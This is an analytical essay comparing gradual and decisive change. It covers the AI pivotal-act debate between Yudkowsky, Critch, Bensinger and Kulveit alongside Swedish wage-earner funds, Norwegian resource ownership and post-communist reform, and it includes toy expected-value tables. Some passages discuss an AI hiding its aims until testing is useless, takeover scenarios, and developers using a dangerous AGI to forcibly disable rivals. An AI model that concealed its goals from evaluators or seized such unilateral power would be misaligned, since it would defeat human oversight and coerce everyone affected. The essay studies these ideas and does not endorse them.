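The argument about co-operatives depends on competition, but not specifically on capitalism. Any organisation that is more careful than its rivals may lose ground to them. Yudkowsky's argument about AI begins with a similar problem.

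### The next developer

Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists dozens of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. "Alignment" usually means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, but Yudkowsky would settle for an AGI that carried out one huge, useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

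The part of his case that concerns decisive action goes roughly like this:

1. Above some level of ability, an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the mistake and try again.
2. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. About two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.
3. A developer that builds only weak, safe systems does nothing to stop the others.
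4. Any AI powerful enough to stop them is powerful enough to be dangerous itself.
5. Therefore the first developers with AGI must use a dangerous system to stop everyone else, and it has to work the first time.

An example with invented numbers shows why he puts so much weight on the other developers. Suppose six developers will each build a powerful AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 - 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If the first developer makes its own system perfectly safe and does nothing more, the other five still leave a chance of 1 - 0.9⁵, or about 41%, which is only about six percentage points lower.

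This is why Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act is necessary. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the processors that run most AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. He writes that "there are no pivotal weak acts." Milder ideas, such as having a language model improve public debate on social media, would leave every other developer free to continue.

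Yudkowsky expects that researchers would work out how to build safe AGI if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He therefore agrees with Popper that people solve hard problems by trial and error, but he thinks this works only when people survive their errors, and that AI removes that condition.

The argument can fail at several points. Nobody can safely test the first premise, and a critic might also deny that the careful developer has to stop the others at all. A commenter on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, an essay from August 2023, argued along these lines that if a trustworthy AI came first, it could build up so much industry and so many defences that a dangerous AI arriving later would be hopelessly outmatched. The essay's author doubted that the public would let even a trustworthy AI expand on that scale.

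The conclusion also depends on a judgement about politics. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an agreement among the major developers to hold back would only buy time, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. The 2023 essay accepts that one safe AI isn't enough, but argues that regulation would have to keep dangerous AI out of careless hands anyway, because the leading companies don't seem to be planning a pivotal act. Regulation strong enough to do that could also stop the leading companies themselves. Yudkowsky has since become a prominent supporter of an international halt.

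### One act or many

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to shut down all its rivals by force has to recruit people who are willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Rivals who hear of the plan have a reason to rush to carry out their own pivotal act first. Even the head of the company might worry that such employees would one day leave with the technology and use it against the company.

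Critch also thought that people who argued for acting alone had overlooked an easier route. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first. It can show these to influential outsiders who doubted they were possible, and those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to make every judgement itself at the last minute.

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many actors bring about an equally large change in separate steps. He imagined an "immune system" for AI, made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that could physically shut down equipment running a rogue AI. Building it would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. Critch thought a pivotal process would be safer because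 the world would change piece by piece, and easier because it would alarm fewer people. He didn't predict that it would succeed.

The boundary between a pivotal act and a process is not always clear. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, another essay from 2023, points out that a pivotal act doesn't have to involve taking over the world, and creating a powerful global institution might be enough if it could prevent dangerous AGI. But if many governments built that institution together over several years, Critch could call it a process. The important disagreement is over whether one actor may impose the change on everyone else.

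John Wentworth, an independent AI researcher, doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments. He noted that scientists had already shown they could make viruses more dangerous in the laboratory, and that the world had not banned this work despite many proposals to regulate it. Another reader replied that governments might take AI more seriously if somebody demonstrated that it could overthrow them. Wentworth later conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work than he had expected, though there was still no ban.

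Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the chance that co-operation would fail. He thought a developer acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for its rivals' reactions, but he gave no calculation.

In the example of the six developers, the result depends heavily on the guessed probabilities. Suppose the first developer tries a pivotal act that has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the attempt fails harmlessly, its five frightened rivals cut corners, and each then has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 - 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

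| Outcome of the attempt | Optimistic guess | Pessimistic guess |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and ends the danger | 60% | 40% |
| Causes a catastrophe | 15% | 15% |
| Fails harmlessly, and rivals rush | 25% | 45% |
| Total chance of catastrophe | 32% | 45% |

Doing nothing carried a 41% risk, so the attempt lowers the risk under the optimistic guess and raises it under the pessimistic one. If companies are already racing as fast as they can, as one of Critch's readers suggested, the plan would frighten them less and the attempt would look better. A pivotal process with a good chance of success could bring the risk below all of these figures. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that could establish the numbers.

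### Who would enforce it?

Yudkowsky replied to Critch by asking how the immune system would work in practice. He argued that somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and that some countries would refuse. He asked what kind of force Critch would use against them and who would control it. He had chosen the destruction of chips as his own example because it was openly frightening, while a vague plan might sound gentler but involve just as much coercion.

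This criticism is fair, since a system of compulsion doesn't become voluntary because many people build it. But the two plans still differ. Governments already enforce laws, and in democracies voters can remove the people who enforce them. A company that disabled its rivals would have no comparable authority.

Long-term enforcement is a problem for a pivotal act as well as for a gradual process. One of Critch's readers pointed out that if a company destroyed the world's chips, governments would treat it as an enemy and build new chips. The reply was that destroying the chips would not then count as a pivotal act, because a pivotal act must also prevent people from replacing them. That keeps the definition consistent, but it means that the "single act" would be followed by years of policing, perhaps by something resembling a world government.

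Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected to Critch's use of the word "safer". It can mean that an action is less likely to cause harm itself, or that harm from any source is less likely after it. In his example, American regulators blocked early COVID-19 tests and so prevented any harm from faulty ones, but much greater harm followed because people went untested. Similarly, extra committees and approvals might stop a careful AI project from doing damage while a careless one overtakes it.

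Bensinger's distinction is sound, but it doesn't automatically favor the pivotal act, because a bold act that fails can do badly on both tests. His point does mean that supporters of a slow process need to show that it would finish before somebody built a dangerous system.

He also suggested that a pivotal act need not be as destructive as Yudkowsky's example. A developer might use AGI to create fast-running simulations of human brains, and thousands of copies of its best thinkers could then monitor the world's AI projects and intervene only where necessary. This might do less damage, but it would still leave a small group supervising everyone else.

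### Smooth change or sudden change

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thought the two sides started from different assumptions. People who expect the abilities of AI to grow smoothly look for many modest improvements that together change the course of AI. People who expect sudden jumps look for one powerful intervention. He compared AI safety to the safety of a nuclear power station, which comes mostly from many layers of protection. A heroic intervention can occasionally prevent a disaster, as storming the control room might have done at Chernobyl, but nobody would design a power station to rely on one.

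The other assumption Kulveit identified was about how likely catastrophe is if nobody does anything unusual. Someone who thinks the current path has a 95% chance of ending in disaster would see a plan with an 80% chance as an improvement, while someone who puts the current risk at 20% would find the same plan appalling.

Bensinger rejected this description of his views. He said that his reasons for expecting sudden change were specific to AI and did not come from a general belief in it. Research in physics, chemistry and biology draws on heavily overlapping skills, and humans never evolved a separate mental organ for any of these sciences. A machine that acquired those skills might therefore become good at many sciences at about the same time. He compared a pivotal act to the specific key that fits a specific lock, and denied that it was a desperate gamble. He also thought that a rule of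 thumb drawn from ordinary complex systems, such as nuclear power stations, could not be used to tell when a situation was an exception.

Kulveit's diagnosis explains why the argument made no progress, but it can't show which assumption is right. That depends on how AI develops and how well defences keep up. By the end, he and Bensinger held nearly opposite opinions. Kulveit gave planned pivotal acts a 2 to 5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger guessed that if humanity was saved, there was a 2 to 5% chance that a pivotal process would have saved it. Bensinger proposed that both sides keep discussing both options in public, since either side might turn out to be wrong.

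### How the socialist and AI arguments compare

Luxemburg and Yudkowsky both argue that small steps fail when they leave somebody able to cancel the benefits. Luxemburg argues that the owners can take back or work around whatever the workers win, and Yudkowsky argues that another developer can destroy everything a careful one has protected. Both conclude that some step has to remove that power, and that smaller steps are useful mainly as preparation for that step.

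| | Luxemburg | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | A mass movement of workers | The first developers with AGI |
| What the act must achieve | Give workers political power | Stop everyone else from building dangerous AGI |
| What delay does | Sharpens the conflicts that lead to revolution | Increases the number of people who could cause a catastrophe |
| What happens after a failure | The movement learns and tries again | Everyone dies |

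The last row matters most. Luxemburg could tell workers not to fear acting too early because she expected them to get further chances and thought they would learn from early defeats. That reasoning doesn't apply to a developer who gets only one attempt. If Yudkowsky is right about the stakes, a premature pivotal act is the worst possible mistake, and Bernstein's warning about people who gain control before they can use it applies much more strongly.

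They also disagree about who is entitled to act. Luxemburg thought that the size of a revolution by millions of people was itself evidence that the time had come. A laboratory acting in secret would have no such evidence, and would look much more like the small band of conspirators she criticised Blanqui for relying on.

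## What happened when societies tried each approach with industry and natural resources?

Luxemburg thought owners would give up democracy before they let a parliament take their factories. In the 1970s, Sweden's unions proposed a law that would have taken most large factories from their owners over about a generation. By then, Norway had spent seventy years bringing its waterfalls into public ownership and was starting to develop its oil. After 1989, governments across eastern Europe owned nearly everything and had to decide how quickly to privatize it. All these countries chose their pace for their own reasons, so the results can't isolate the effect of pace, but they do show who resisted and at what point.

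### A slow transfer of Swedish industry

Swedish unions bargained for equal pay for the same work at every company. This held wages down at the most profitable companies, and the money they could have paid workers went to shareholders instead. According to nordics.info's *Wage earner funds in Sweden, 1960s & 70s*, a union congress had raised the problem as early as 1951. Twenty years later the main union confederation, LO, commissioned a study from one of its economists, Rudolf Meidner. In *Employee Investment Funds* (1978), the English edition of his report, Meidner lists three aims: to support the equal-pay policy, to counteract the concentration of wealth, and to increase employees' influence over the economy.

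Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025) dates the plan's first presentation to 27 August 1975. Every year, each company above a certain size would issue new shares worth 20% of its pre-tax profits and give them to union-controlled funds. The profits would stay in the company. Ikebe's *Contradictions of Social Democracy* (2022) gives the other details. The minimum size would be between 50 and 100 employees, which would bring in companies with 60 to 70% of the workforce. Neither the funds nor individual workers could ever sell the shares, and much of the dividend income would pay for workers' education, research and culture.

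Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its profits are 10% of its equity, the value of everything the shareholders own. A fifth of those profits is 2% of equity, so the company gives the funds 2 new shares. The next year it gives them 2% of 102, and so on. The old owners never lose a share, but after t years their 100 shares are part of a total of 100 × 1.02ᵗ. If s is the yearly issue, the funds' share of the company is:

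> 1 - (1 + s)⁻ᵗ

If a company issues the funds new shares equal to 2% of its existing shares each year, its total number of shares doubles in 35 years (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2), and the funds then own half the company. More profitable companies would reach that point sooner.

| Profits as a share of equity | New shares each year | Funds' share after 10 years | Funds' share after 25 years | Time to reach half |
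|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 9% | 22% | About 70 years |
| 10% | 2% | 18% | 39% | 35 years |
| 15% | 3% | 26% | 52% | About 23 years |
| 20% | 4% | 32% | 62% | About 18 years |

Most figures in LO's own table, which Ikebe reprints, are a percentage point or two lower, including 49% after 35 years. One entry, 74% after a century at 5% profits, must be a mistake, because the formula gives 63%.

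Meidner insisted on newly issued shares because a fund that bought existing ones would have depended on the willingness of the owners it was meant to replace to sell them. Only about 130 of Sweden's roughly 100,000 joint-stock companies were on the stock exchange, and only 3 to 6% of the listed shares changed hands in a year. The new shares also had to carry full voting rights, since some Swedish companies had old shares with 1,000 times the voting power of others.

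No single year's share issue would have changed who ran a company, but anyone could work out roughly when the funds would take control, and Meidner was open about the purpose. "We want to deprive the old capital owners of their power," he told a union magazine, in an interview that Westerberg quotes in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* (2022). Sweden held elections every three years, so the plan would have had to survive about eleven elections before the funds held a majority of a typical company's shares.

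### How the plan shrank

LO's congress accepted the plan in June 1976 but left the rate of build-up open. In September the unions' political allies, the Social Democrats, lost the general election. A joint working group of the party and LO produced a milder version in 1978, which covered only companies with more than 500 employees and let parliament reset the 20% rate every five years. The party's board still rejected it. By 1981 the plan no longer included the compulsory share issue. The funds would instead buy shares at market prices, with money from a payroll charge and a tax on profits.

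Employers campaigned against this version too. Between September 1981 and August 1982, public opposition rose from 38% to 57%, while support fell from 27% to 15%. The Social Democrats still won the 1982 election, because voters cared more about jobs and the economy. On 4 October 1983, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched against the funds in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. Parliament passed the law that December.

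The law set up five regional funds and financed them only until 1990. None could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. By the end of 1991 the five together owned 2.6% of the value of the Stockholm stock exchange. Under the original plan, a covered company with profits at 10% of equity would have issued enough shares over eight years to give the funds about 15% ownership.

Historians disagree about why the Social Democrats abandoned Meidner's version. Westerberg thinks the employers' refusal to compromise pushed the party to soften it repeatedly. Ikebe blames the party's leaders, who had built the welfare state on private industry and did not want to replace it. The timing partly supports Ikebe, since the heaviest business campaigning, from 1981 to 1983, came after the compulsory share issue had been dropped. But the leaders may have retreated because they expected such opposition,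 especially as the party had just lost an election.

Luxemburg expected owners to resist, and they did. She was wrong, at least in this case, that they would abandon parliament, because they marched, published and waited for the next election instead. But they never faced a law that would actually have taken their companies, which would have been a harder test of their commitment to parliament.

The funds were also a small test of Bernstein's claim about learning on the job. Union members held seven of the nine seats on each board, and none had managed investments professionally. Government auditors later found that the funds had done about 5% worse than a comparable share index. But Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, judged that the funds had generally met their financial targets, though they had given workers little influence. The two verdicts differ largely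 because Pontusson and Kuruvilla's figures end in 1989, when the funds were comfortably ahead of target, and share prices fell sharply in the next two years.

Some of the funds' trouble came from hostile owners and investors. H&M's majority owner refused to accept a director nominated by one of the funds, and established investors repeatedly declined to share risks with them. The southern fund reported that it had become better at choosing small companies over the years, so its managers probably did learn something, even though others in the industry hoped they would fail.

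A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election, and its first bill was to abolish the funds. It divided the assets, eventually worth about 27 billion kronor, among research foundations and venture capital companies, partly so that a later Social Democratic government could not restore the funds. Auditors thought the haste had cost 3 billion kronor. One of the new companies, Bure, later invested heavily in private hospitals and schools.

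Supporters of gradual democratic control would struggle to call this a failure of the process, since people had years to consider the plan, most came to oppose it, and an elected government ended it. But the policy had advanced in small steps, and the government ended it with a decisive intervention designed to be hard to undo. The Swedish case doesn't show that a sudden transfer would have lasted longer, and party leaders who rejected a 35-year transfer were unlikely to have supported an overnight one.

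### Norway's waterfalls

Norway's public ownership of hydropower began with an emergency measure. In Norwegian law the power in a waterfall belongs to whoever owns the land, and in the early 1900s foreign companies were buying up the best sites. The government sent parliament a bill on 7 April 1906, and it became law on 12 June. Norwegians called it the Panic Act. *Energy Policy in Norway* (1983) says its immediate aim was to prevent a foreign takeover, and that the lasting law, the Concession Act of 1917, took years of legal debate and political struggle. Under the 1917 Act, which the Norwegian Ministry of Petroleum and Energy translates as the *Industrial Licensing Act* (1917), only the state may acquire a large waterfall without a licence.

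A law of 1909 had already introduced the most important condition, reversion. Private companies received licences that generally lasted about 60 years. When a licence expired, the state took over the waterfall and the power station without paying for them. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces European market rules in Norway, notes that this included the machinery and the workers' housing. Public bodies could hold licences indefinitely. As a result, private companies built many of the early plants and ran them for decades, while ownership gradually passed to the public. The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *The History of Norwegian Hydropower in 5 Minutes* (2016) puts the public share of generating capacity at 90%.

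Norway's gradual approach nearly failed in 1918, when the Supreme Court heard a claim that reversion violated the constitution's ban on taking property without compensation. *1918 Waterfall Case (Norway)* records a vote of four to three in the state's favour. The majority reasoned that a company accepted reversion voluntarily when it took the licence, so the state was not seizing anything.

The state had set the terms before most of the investors arrived, although it did not own the waterfalls first. Investors could therefore decide whether a plant was worth building under those terms. Swedish shareholders, by contrast, would have faced new terms for companies they already owned.

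The timing of the loss matters as well. Suppose a company pays the same total dividend every year and its owners discount the future at 5% a year. Under a 60-year licence, they lose every dividend after year 60. On the day they sign, that loss is worth 1/1.05⁶⁰, or about 5% of the company's value. Under Meidner's plan, with new shares issued at 2% a year, the owners' part of the dividend starts shrinking in the first year. Its value falls from 1/0.05, or 20 years' dividends, to 1/(1.02 × 1.05 - 1), or about 14. They lose about 30%, before any allowance for the tax relief that the plan offered. By this rough calculation, the Swedish scheme was about six times as costly to the owners who had to decide whether to fight it, even though they would still have held half of their company at year 35, while Norway's owners were giving up the whole asset.

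The most serious modern challenge to reversion came from outside Norway. In 2007 the EFTA Court, which decides disputes over the European market rules that Norway has accepted, found that the licensing law treated private companies unfairly. According to the Surveillance Authority's *College Decision 376/10/COL* (2010), the court reasoned that Norway claimed to want public ownership but gave officials wide discretion to prolong private ownership. Norway could have complied by giving private companies permanent licences. Instead, the government removed the inconsistency by making the law stricter, and announced in *The right of reversion* (2007) that the resources would stay in public hands. The new rules, listed in a document from Stortinget, Norway's parliament, reserved new licences for public bodies and banned the sale of more than a third of a publicly owned plant to private buyers.

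Public ownership was thus stronger after the lost court case. *Vasskrafta mellom EØS og marknad*, a thesis on the dispute, finds that the parties broadly agreed in favour of it. By then many towns and counties owned power stations and relied on the income, whereas few Swedes had felt any benefit from the wage-earner funds.

### Oil, and where the money went

The Norwegian state took ownership of its offshore oil before the oil companies came. In May and June 1963 it declared sovereignty over its part of the continental shelf and made itself the owner of whatever lay beneath. Nobody had yet found oil there, and the first major discovery, the Ekofisk field, came in 1969. Settling ownership in a few weeks was a decisive intervention, but it provoked little domestic resistance because there was no oil industry to dispossess.

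The later steps were slower. Parliament founded a state oil company, Statoil, in 1972, and for years gave it a stake of at least half in each new production licence. Foreign companies did much of the early work, and Statoil learned from them. The American company Mobil developed the huge Statfjord field and ran it until Statoil took over in 1987. Bernstein had recommended acquiring an industry this way, with more responsibility as competence grew.

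Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and in 1975 Norway's parliament added a special tax on oil profits. The tax worsened the terms for companies that had already spent heavily on platforms, so Norway changed the rules after companies invested as well as regulating in advance. The companies stayed because the oil was still very profitable and the fields couldn't be moved. The combined tax rate on oil profits is now 78%.

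In 1990 Norway's parliament created a fund to save the state's oil income, and the first deposit followed in 1996. Since 2001, governments have tried to spend only the fund's expected real return, which they first put at 4% a year and later at 3%. The fund held nearly 20 trillion kroner by the end of 2024. The spending rule is a guideline that any parliament can relax, and several did so in bad years without abandoning it. Parliament also changed its policy on Statoil, the state oil company, selling part of it to private investors in 2001 while keeping a large majority.

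Norway's fund has a different purpose from Meidner's. It owns small stakes in thousands of foreign companies and does not try to run them, so it gives Norwegians wealth but little control over production. In 2019 Bernie Sanders, whose later bill concerns public stakes in AI companies, campaigned on a plan between the two, under which large firms would issue shares until a workers' fund owned 20% of them.

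Waterfalls and oilfields are also unusually easy to govern slowly. They can't move abroad when the law changes, and hydropower technology in 1960 was still recognisably the technology of 1910. Norway also had an elected parliament and a capable civil service before it had oil. Many states that owned their oil from the beginning, including Nigeria and Venezuela, ended up without a comparable fund or much public control over the money. Early ownership clearly wasn't enough to produce Norway's success, though it may well have been necessary.

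### Reform at once or in stages after communism

The communist states of eastern Europe were trying to reduce state control when their governments fell, and the governments that replaced them went much further. Prices, trade, banks and factories all had to change, and each change depended on the others. This makes the region a better test of how fast to carry out linked reforms than of who should own industry.

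Hellman (1998) argued in *Winners Take All* that the most damaging opponents of reform were those who had already grown rich from its first stages. Most economists had worried instead about people who lost jobs or savings. They expected reform to make life worse before it made life better, and feared that these people would vote the reformers out before any benefits arrived. Some therefore wanted governments to protect reform from voters during the painful years, even if that meant giving unelected experts more power.

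Suppose a government lets companies trade abroad but keeps the domestic price of oil at 10 when the world price is 100. A manager with access to state oil can make 90 on every barrel by exporting it. Freeing the domestic price would end that profit, so the manager has every reason to block this next reform. Similarly, bankers who profited from high inflation opposed attempts to stop it, and new owners who were stripping their companies' assets opposed laws to protect other shareholders. These people wanted reform to stop where it was, not a return to communism.

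The theory predicts that countries stuck halfway through reform will do worst. Hellman sorted the countries that had avoided war into four groups by how far they had freed prices, trade and private business, then compared the groups' output and inequality. He measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100.

| Extent of reform | Fall in output since 1989 | Rise in Gini coefficient |
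|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 19% | 18% |
| High intermediate | 35% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 43% | 53% |
| Slow | 28% | 30% |

The output figures run to 1993 or 1994, and the inequality figures start in 1987 or 1988. Russia's Gini coefficient doubled. By these figures, a country that had barely started reform was better off than one that had stopped partway through.

Voters threatened reform less than economists had feared. In six of the eleven more reformed countries, they voted out a reforming government, but the reforms mostly stayed. Across the region, Hellman found only two small reversals in reform scores between 1989 and 1994. Countries with stronger political rights had reformed further, with a correlation of 0.78. Hellman's explanation is that elections and coalition governments gave ordinary people, who were hurt by half-finished reform, some power against those who profited from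 it.

Partial reform is different from gradual reform, so this evidence is not simply a victory for doing everything at once. Reform can stall even when it starts fast, and a slow programme can continue until it is complete. Hungary's first elected government explicitly chose a gradual strategy, and the country still finished in the advanced group. Poland, the most famous case of rapid reform, freed most of its prices at the start of 1990 but took years to privatise its large companies. Even the boldest government passes through a stage of partial reform, because it can free prices overnight but needs much longer to create honest courts and competent banks.

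The statistics have serious weaknesses too, and Hellman warns that his figures can't establish cause and effect. The advanced group had only five members. Most of them were close to Western Europe, had spent about forty years under communism, compared with Russia's seventy, and hoped to join the European Union. Those advantages could have produced democracy, thorough reform and a quicker recovery. Hellman cites a study by Anders Åslund, Peter Boone and Simon Johnson that found no direct correlation between reform and lost output after allowing for some other differences between countries. But the study did not test for the pattern in the table, in which countries in the middle do worst, and its comparison of individual countries agreed with his findings.

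Output was hard to measure. Communist statistics counted goods that nobody wanted, and early post-communist statistics missed many new private businesses, so official figures exaggerated the collapse. The Gini figures also have gaps. Hellman's account of how early winners behave is therefore better supported than any estimate of how much harm a particular speed of reform did.

### China's two sets of prices

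China kept its old system running while a market grew beside it, an arrangement economists call a dual-track system. From 1978, as Tang describes in *Market Formation in China from 1978* (2021), farmers had to deliver a quota to the government before they could sell anything on the market, and people in the cities still received cheap food.

A farmer might owe the state 100 sacks of grain at 1 yuan each when the market price is 2. If the farmer grows 120 sacks, the first 100 bring in 100 yuan and the other 20 bring in 40. City households still get their 100 cheap sacks, so nobody is worse off than before, which is why Lau, Qian and Roland (2000) called their article on the system *Reform without Losers*. The farmer also has the right incentive, because each additional sack earns the market price.

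If the quota stays fixed while output grows, the planned part of the economy shrinks in relative terms without anyone abolishing it. With growth of 7% a year, a quota that began as the whole harvest would be about half of it after ten years. Under Meidner's scheme, the old owners' 100 shares became a smaller part of the company in the same way. But Meidner's funds grew by taking part of the profits that would otherwise have belonged to the owners, while China's market grew out of extra production, so the people who relied on the plan had much less reason to fight the change.

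The system also created the same kind of price gap that did so much harm in Russia. An official who could get steel at the plan price and sell it at the market price made money without producing anything. Bramall argues in *Chinese Transition Paths* that this created a class that grew rich on the difference, and he traces much of China's present inequality to it. Anger at such profiteering helped bring protesters onto the streets in 1989. The reform is "without losers" only if the cheap goods reach the people entitled to them, because a factory loses when an official diverts the steel it was supposed to receive.

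China's leaders tried to speed up reform in the summer of 1988 by announcing that they would free most of the remaining prices. People rushed to empty their bank accounts and stock up before prices rose, and the government retreated within weeks. This suggests that sudden reform was dangerous in China, though the announcement came at a bad moment, when inflation was already high.

It is also unclear whether China grew because it reformed slowly and in the right order. Fan and Woo (2009), in *The Parallel Partial Progression (PPP) Approach to Institutional Transformation in Transition Economies*, reject the idea that the order of reforms explains China's growth. They think it matters more that the parts of an economy fit together at each stage, which would mean making progress on many reforms at once. Hellman's evidence supports their view, since his early winners made their money from mismatches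 between reformed and unreformed parts of the economy. China also started from a very different position than the Soviet Union. About seven in ten Chinese workers were on farms in 1978, so new industries could hire them without closing old ones, while most Soviet workers were already in state factories and offices.

China's gradual reforms weren't democratic. The Communist Party decided what to try and what to drop, and in June 1989 it sent the army against the protesters. China's experience shows that a government can replace an economic system piece by piece, but not whether voters would have given it enough time.

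Eastern Europe may not have been able to follow China's approach. In an earlier paper, *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization*, Lau and colleagues specify that the state must keep enforcing the original plan while the market grows. By the end of 1991, Soviet factories were ignoring state orders, the republics were keeping their produce, and the government that had written the plan no longer existed.

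## Where does the case for gradualism weaken?

China's gradual reforms depended on the old plan continuing to work, and gradual control of a technology also depends on certain conditions. For example, small steps have to reveal dangers in time, and rivals must not use the delay to get permanently ahead. When one of these conditions fails, the case for gradual control weakens, but a decisive leap may still not be the best choice.

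### Trials that reveal nothing

In the earlier adoption example, the technology had an 80% chance of being safe (+10) and a 20% chance of being harmful (-100), and a trial that reduced the payoff by 3 always revealed which it was. Suppose instead that the harm appears only after full adoption, when nobody can reverse it. The trial then looks reassuring whether or not the technology is safe, and the society adopts the technology.

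| Choice | Trial always detects harm | Trial never detects harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully now | -12 | -12 |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 |
| Run the trial, then adopt unless it reveals harm | +5 | -15 |

The society loses 3 on the trial and then takes the same gamble as one that adopted at once, so its average is -12 - 3 = -15. Refusal is now the best choice and the trial the worst, but immediate adoption is still a bad one. Someone who thinks that AI's dangers will stay hidden until it is too late therefore has a reason to support a halt. They would need another reason, such as a dangerous rival, to justify hurrying.

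Most real tests fall in between. If the trial detects a harmful technology with probability d, the average is -15 + 20d. That beats immediate adoption once d passes 15%, but beats refusal only once d passes 75%. A trial that detects half of all harmful technologies averages -5. A society that knew the trial was this weak would refuse the technology even after a clean result, and would lose only the 3 from running the trial.

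Testing an AI system could reveal little if the system hid its aims until it could act on them. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on how people might lose control to AI, argues that by the time anyone could see an AI takeover coming, it might be too late to respond. The same goes for a coup by people using AI. In both cases, whoever was behind it would also be working hard to defeat any response.

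A gradualist can reply that societies can improve their tests. A trial that lowers the payoff by 5 instead of 3, but catches 90% of harmful technologies, averages +1, which is slightly better than refusing. Gradual control also includes the option of not taking the next step. A legislature that renews a ban every year until the tests are good enough is still governing gradually, because it can change its mind.

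### A rival that doesn't wait

Now suppose the trial works perfectly again, but another country or company might gain a permanent lead while the society hesitates. This happens with probability q, and the society would lose 40 if it did. Assume immediate adoption removes the danger completely, while refusal and the trial both leave the society exposed. Immediate adoption still averages -12, refusal averages -40q, and the trial averages 5 - 40q.

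| Chance that a rival gains a permanent lead | Adopt now | Refuse | Trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | -12 | 0 | +5 |
| 12.5% | -12 | -5 | 0 |
| 30% | -12 | -12 | -7 |
| 42.5% | -12 | -17 | -12 |
| 60% | -12 | -24 | -19 |

The trial's average turns negative when q passes 12.5%, but the trial remains the best choice until q reaches 42.5%, because refusal no longer guarantees zero. Refusal does worse than immediate adoption from 30% onwards, so a strong rival weakens the case for halting alone sooner than it weakens the case for small steps.

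These results depend heavily on the assumption that immediate adoption removes the danger of falling behind. If it only halves that chance, immediate adoption averages -12 - 20q, and the trial has the higher average until q reaches 85%. Haste may also frighten the rival into hurrying, and both countries can end up taking the gamble that averages -12.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower form of the same pressure. A country that keeps people in charge of defence, economic planning and regulation might fall behind countries that give more of this work to AI. If only some countries limit AI's role, the most powerful economies could be those whose citizens have the least influence. The paper quotes a study of competition between states which concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

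*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is more hopeful about co-operation. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and governments can regulate the companies. Trustworthy AI might also help them reach agreements, though this assumes that somebody has already made AI trustworthy. In the example, an agreement that cut q from 50% to 20% would make immediate adoption the worst of the three choices instead of the best.

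### Reforms that work only together

Even a society with good tests and no rivals could learn the wrong lesson from a small step, because some reforms do harm on their own but help when combined with others. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general version of this problem, known as the theory of the second best. If an economy would work best under ten conditions but cannot meet one of them, meeting more of the other nine may make people worse off.

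Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, summarises an example from the original article. A small country makes one good, imports two others and charges the same tariff on both. The tariffs lead people to buy too much of the domestic good and too little of the imports. The country can change only one tariff, and the best new rate depends on which goods people use together.

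Suppose a country bakes its own bread and imports butter and rice. The best tariff on butter is higher than the one on rice, even though abolishing the butter tariff looks like half of free trade. People eat butter with bread, so cheaper butter would lead them to buy even more bread. If the imports were tea and sugar, the best policy might be to subsidise tea, because people who drank more of it would also buy more sugar. A partial cut is best when the import competes with both of the other goods.

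A gradualist therefore can't assume that every step towards a good system is an improvement. In the half-reformed economies that enriched Hellman's early winners, free trade in oil did harm while the domestic price stayed low.

Lipsey recommends piecemeal improvements rather than reforming everything at once, with officials judging each case on evidence about the particular market. His view is close to Popper's, but he offers no general rule about which small steps will help. He argues that real economies depart from the ideal in so many ways that nobody can calculate the best overall arrangement. When companies are inventing new technology, nobody can even define the best use of resources until the results are known, so a decisive reformer has no reliable blueprint either.

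When officials have no such evidence, the safest choice may be to do nothing. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had argued that they should then apply the textbook rule in each market. Lipsey, in *Generality versus Context Specificity*, replies that Ng's assumptions favour leaving policy where it is. Suppose that welfare is 100 minus the square of the distance from the best policy, and that a government is 3 units away but doesn't know in which direction. Staying put gives 91. Moving 1 unit gives 96 or 84, an average of 90, and moving 3 units gives 100 or 64, an average of 82. In this example, the larger the move, the lower the average welfare. Lipsey adds that the losses can't keep growing faster for ever, so staying put isn't always the best choice either.

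### When linked reforms should still come in stages

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models the choice eastern European governments faced about how fast to reform and in what order, when nobody could be sure how a package of reforms would turn out.

A simple example shows why stages can help. Suppose two reforms are worth 20 together if they suit the country. If they don't, the country will undo them and lose 12 after both reforms, but only 4 after one. Waiting between the two brings a loss of 2, because the new institutions don't fit the old ones.

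| Strategy | Average if the chance of success is 30% | Average if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both reforms at once | -2.4 | 4 |
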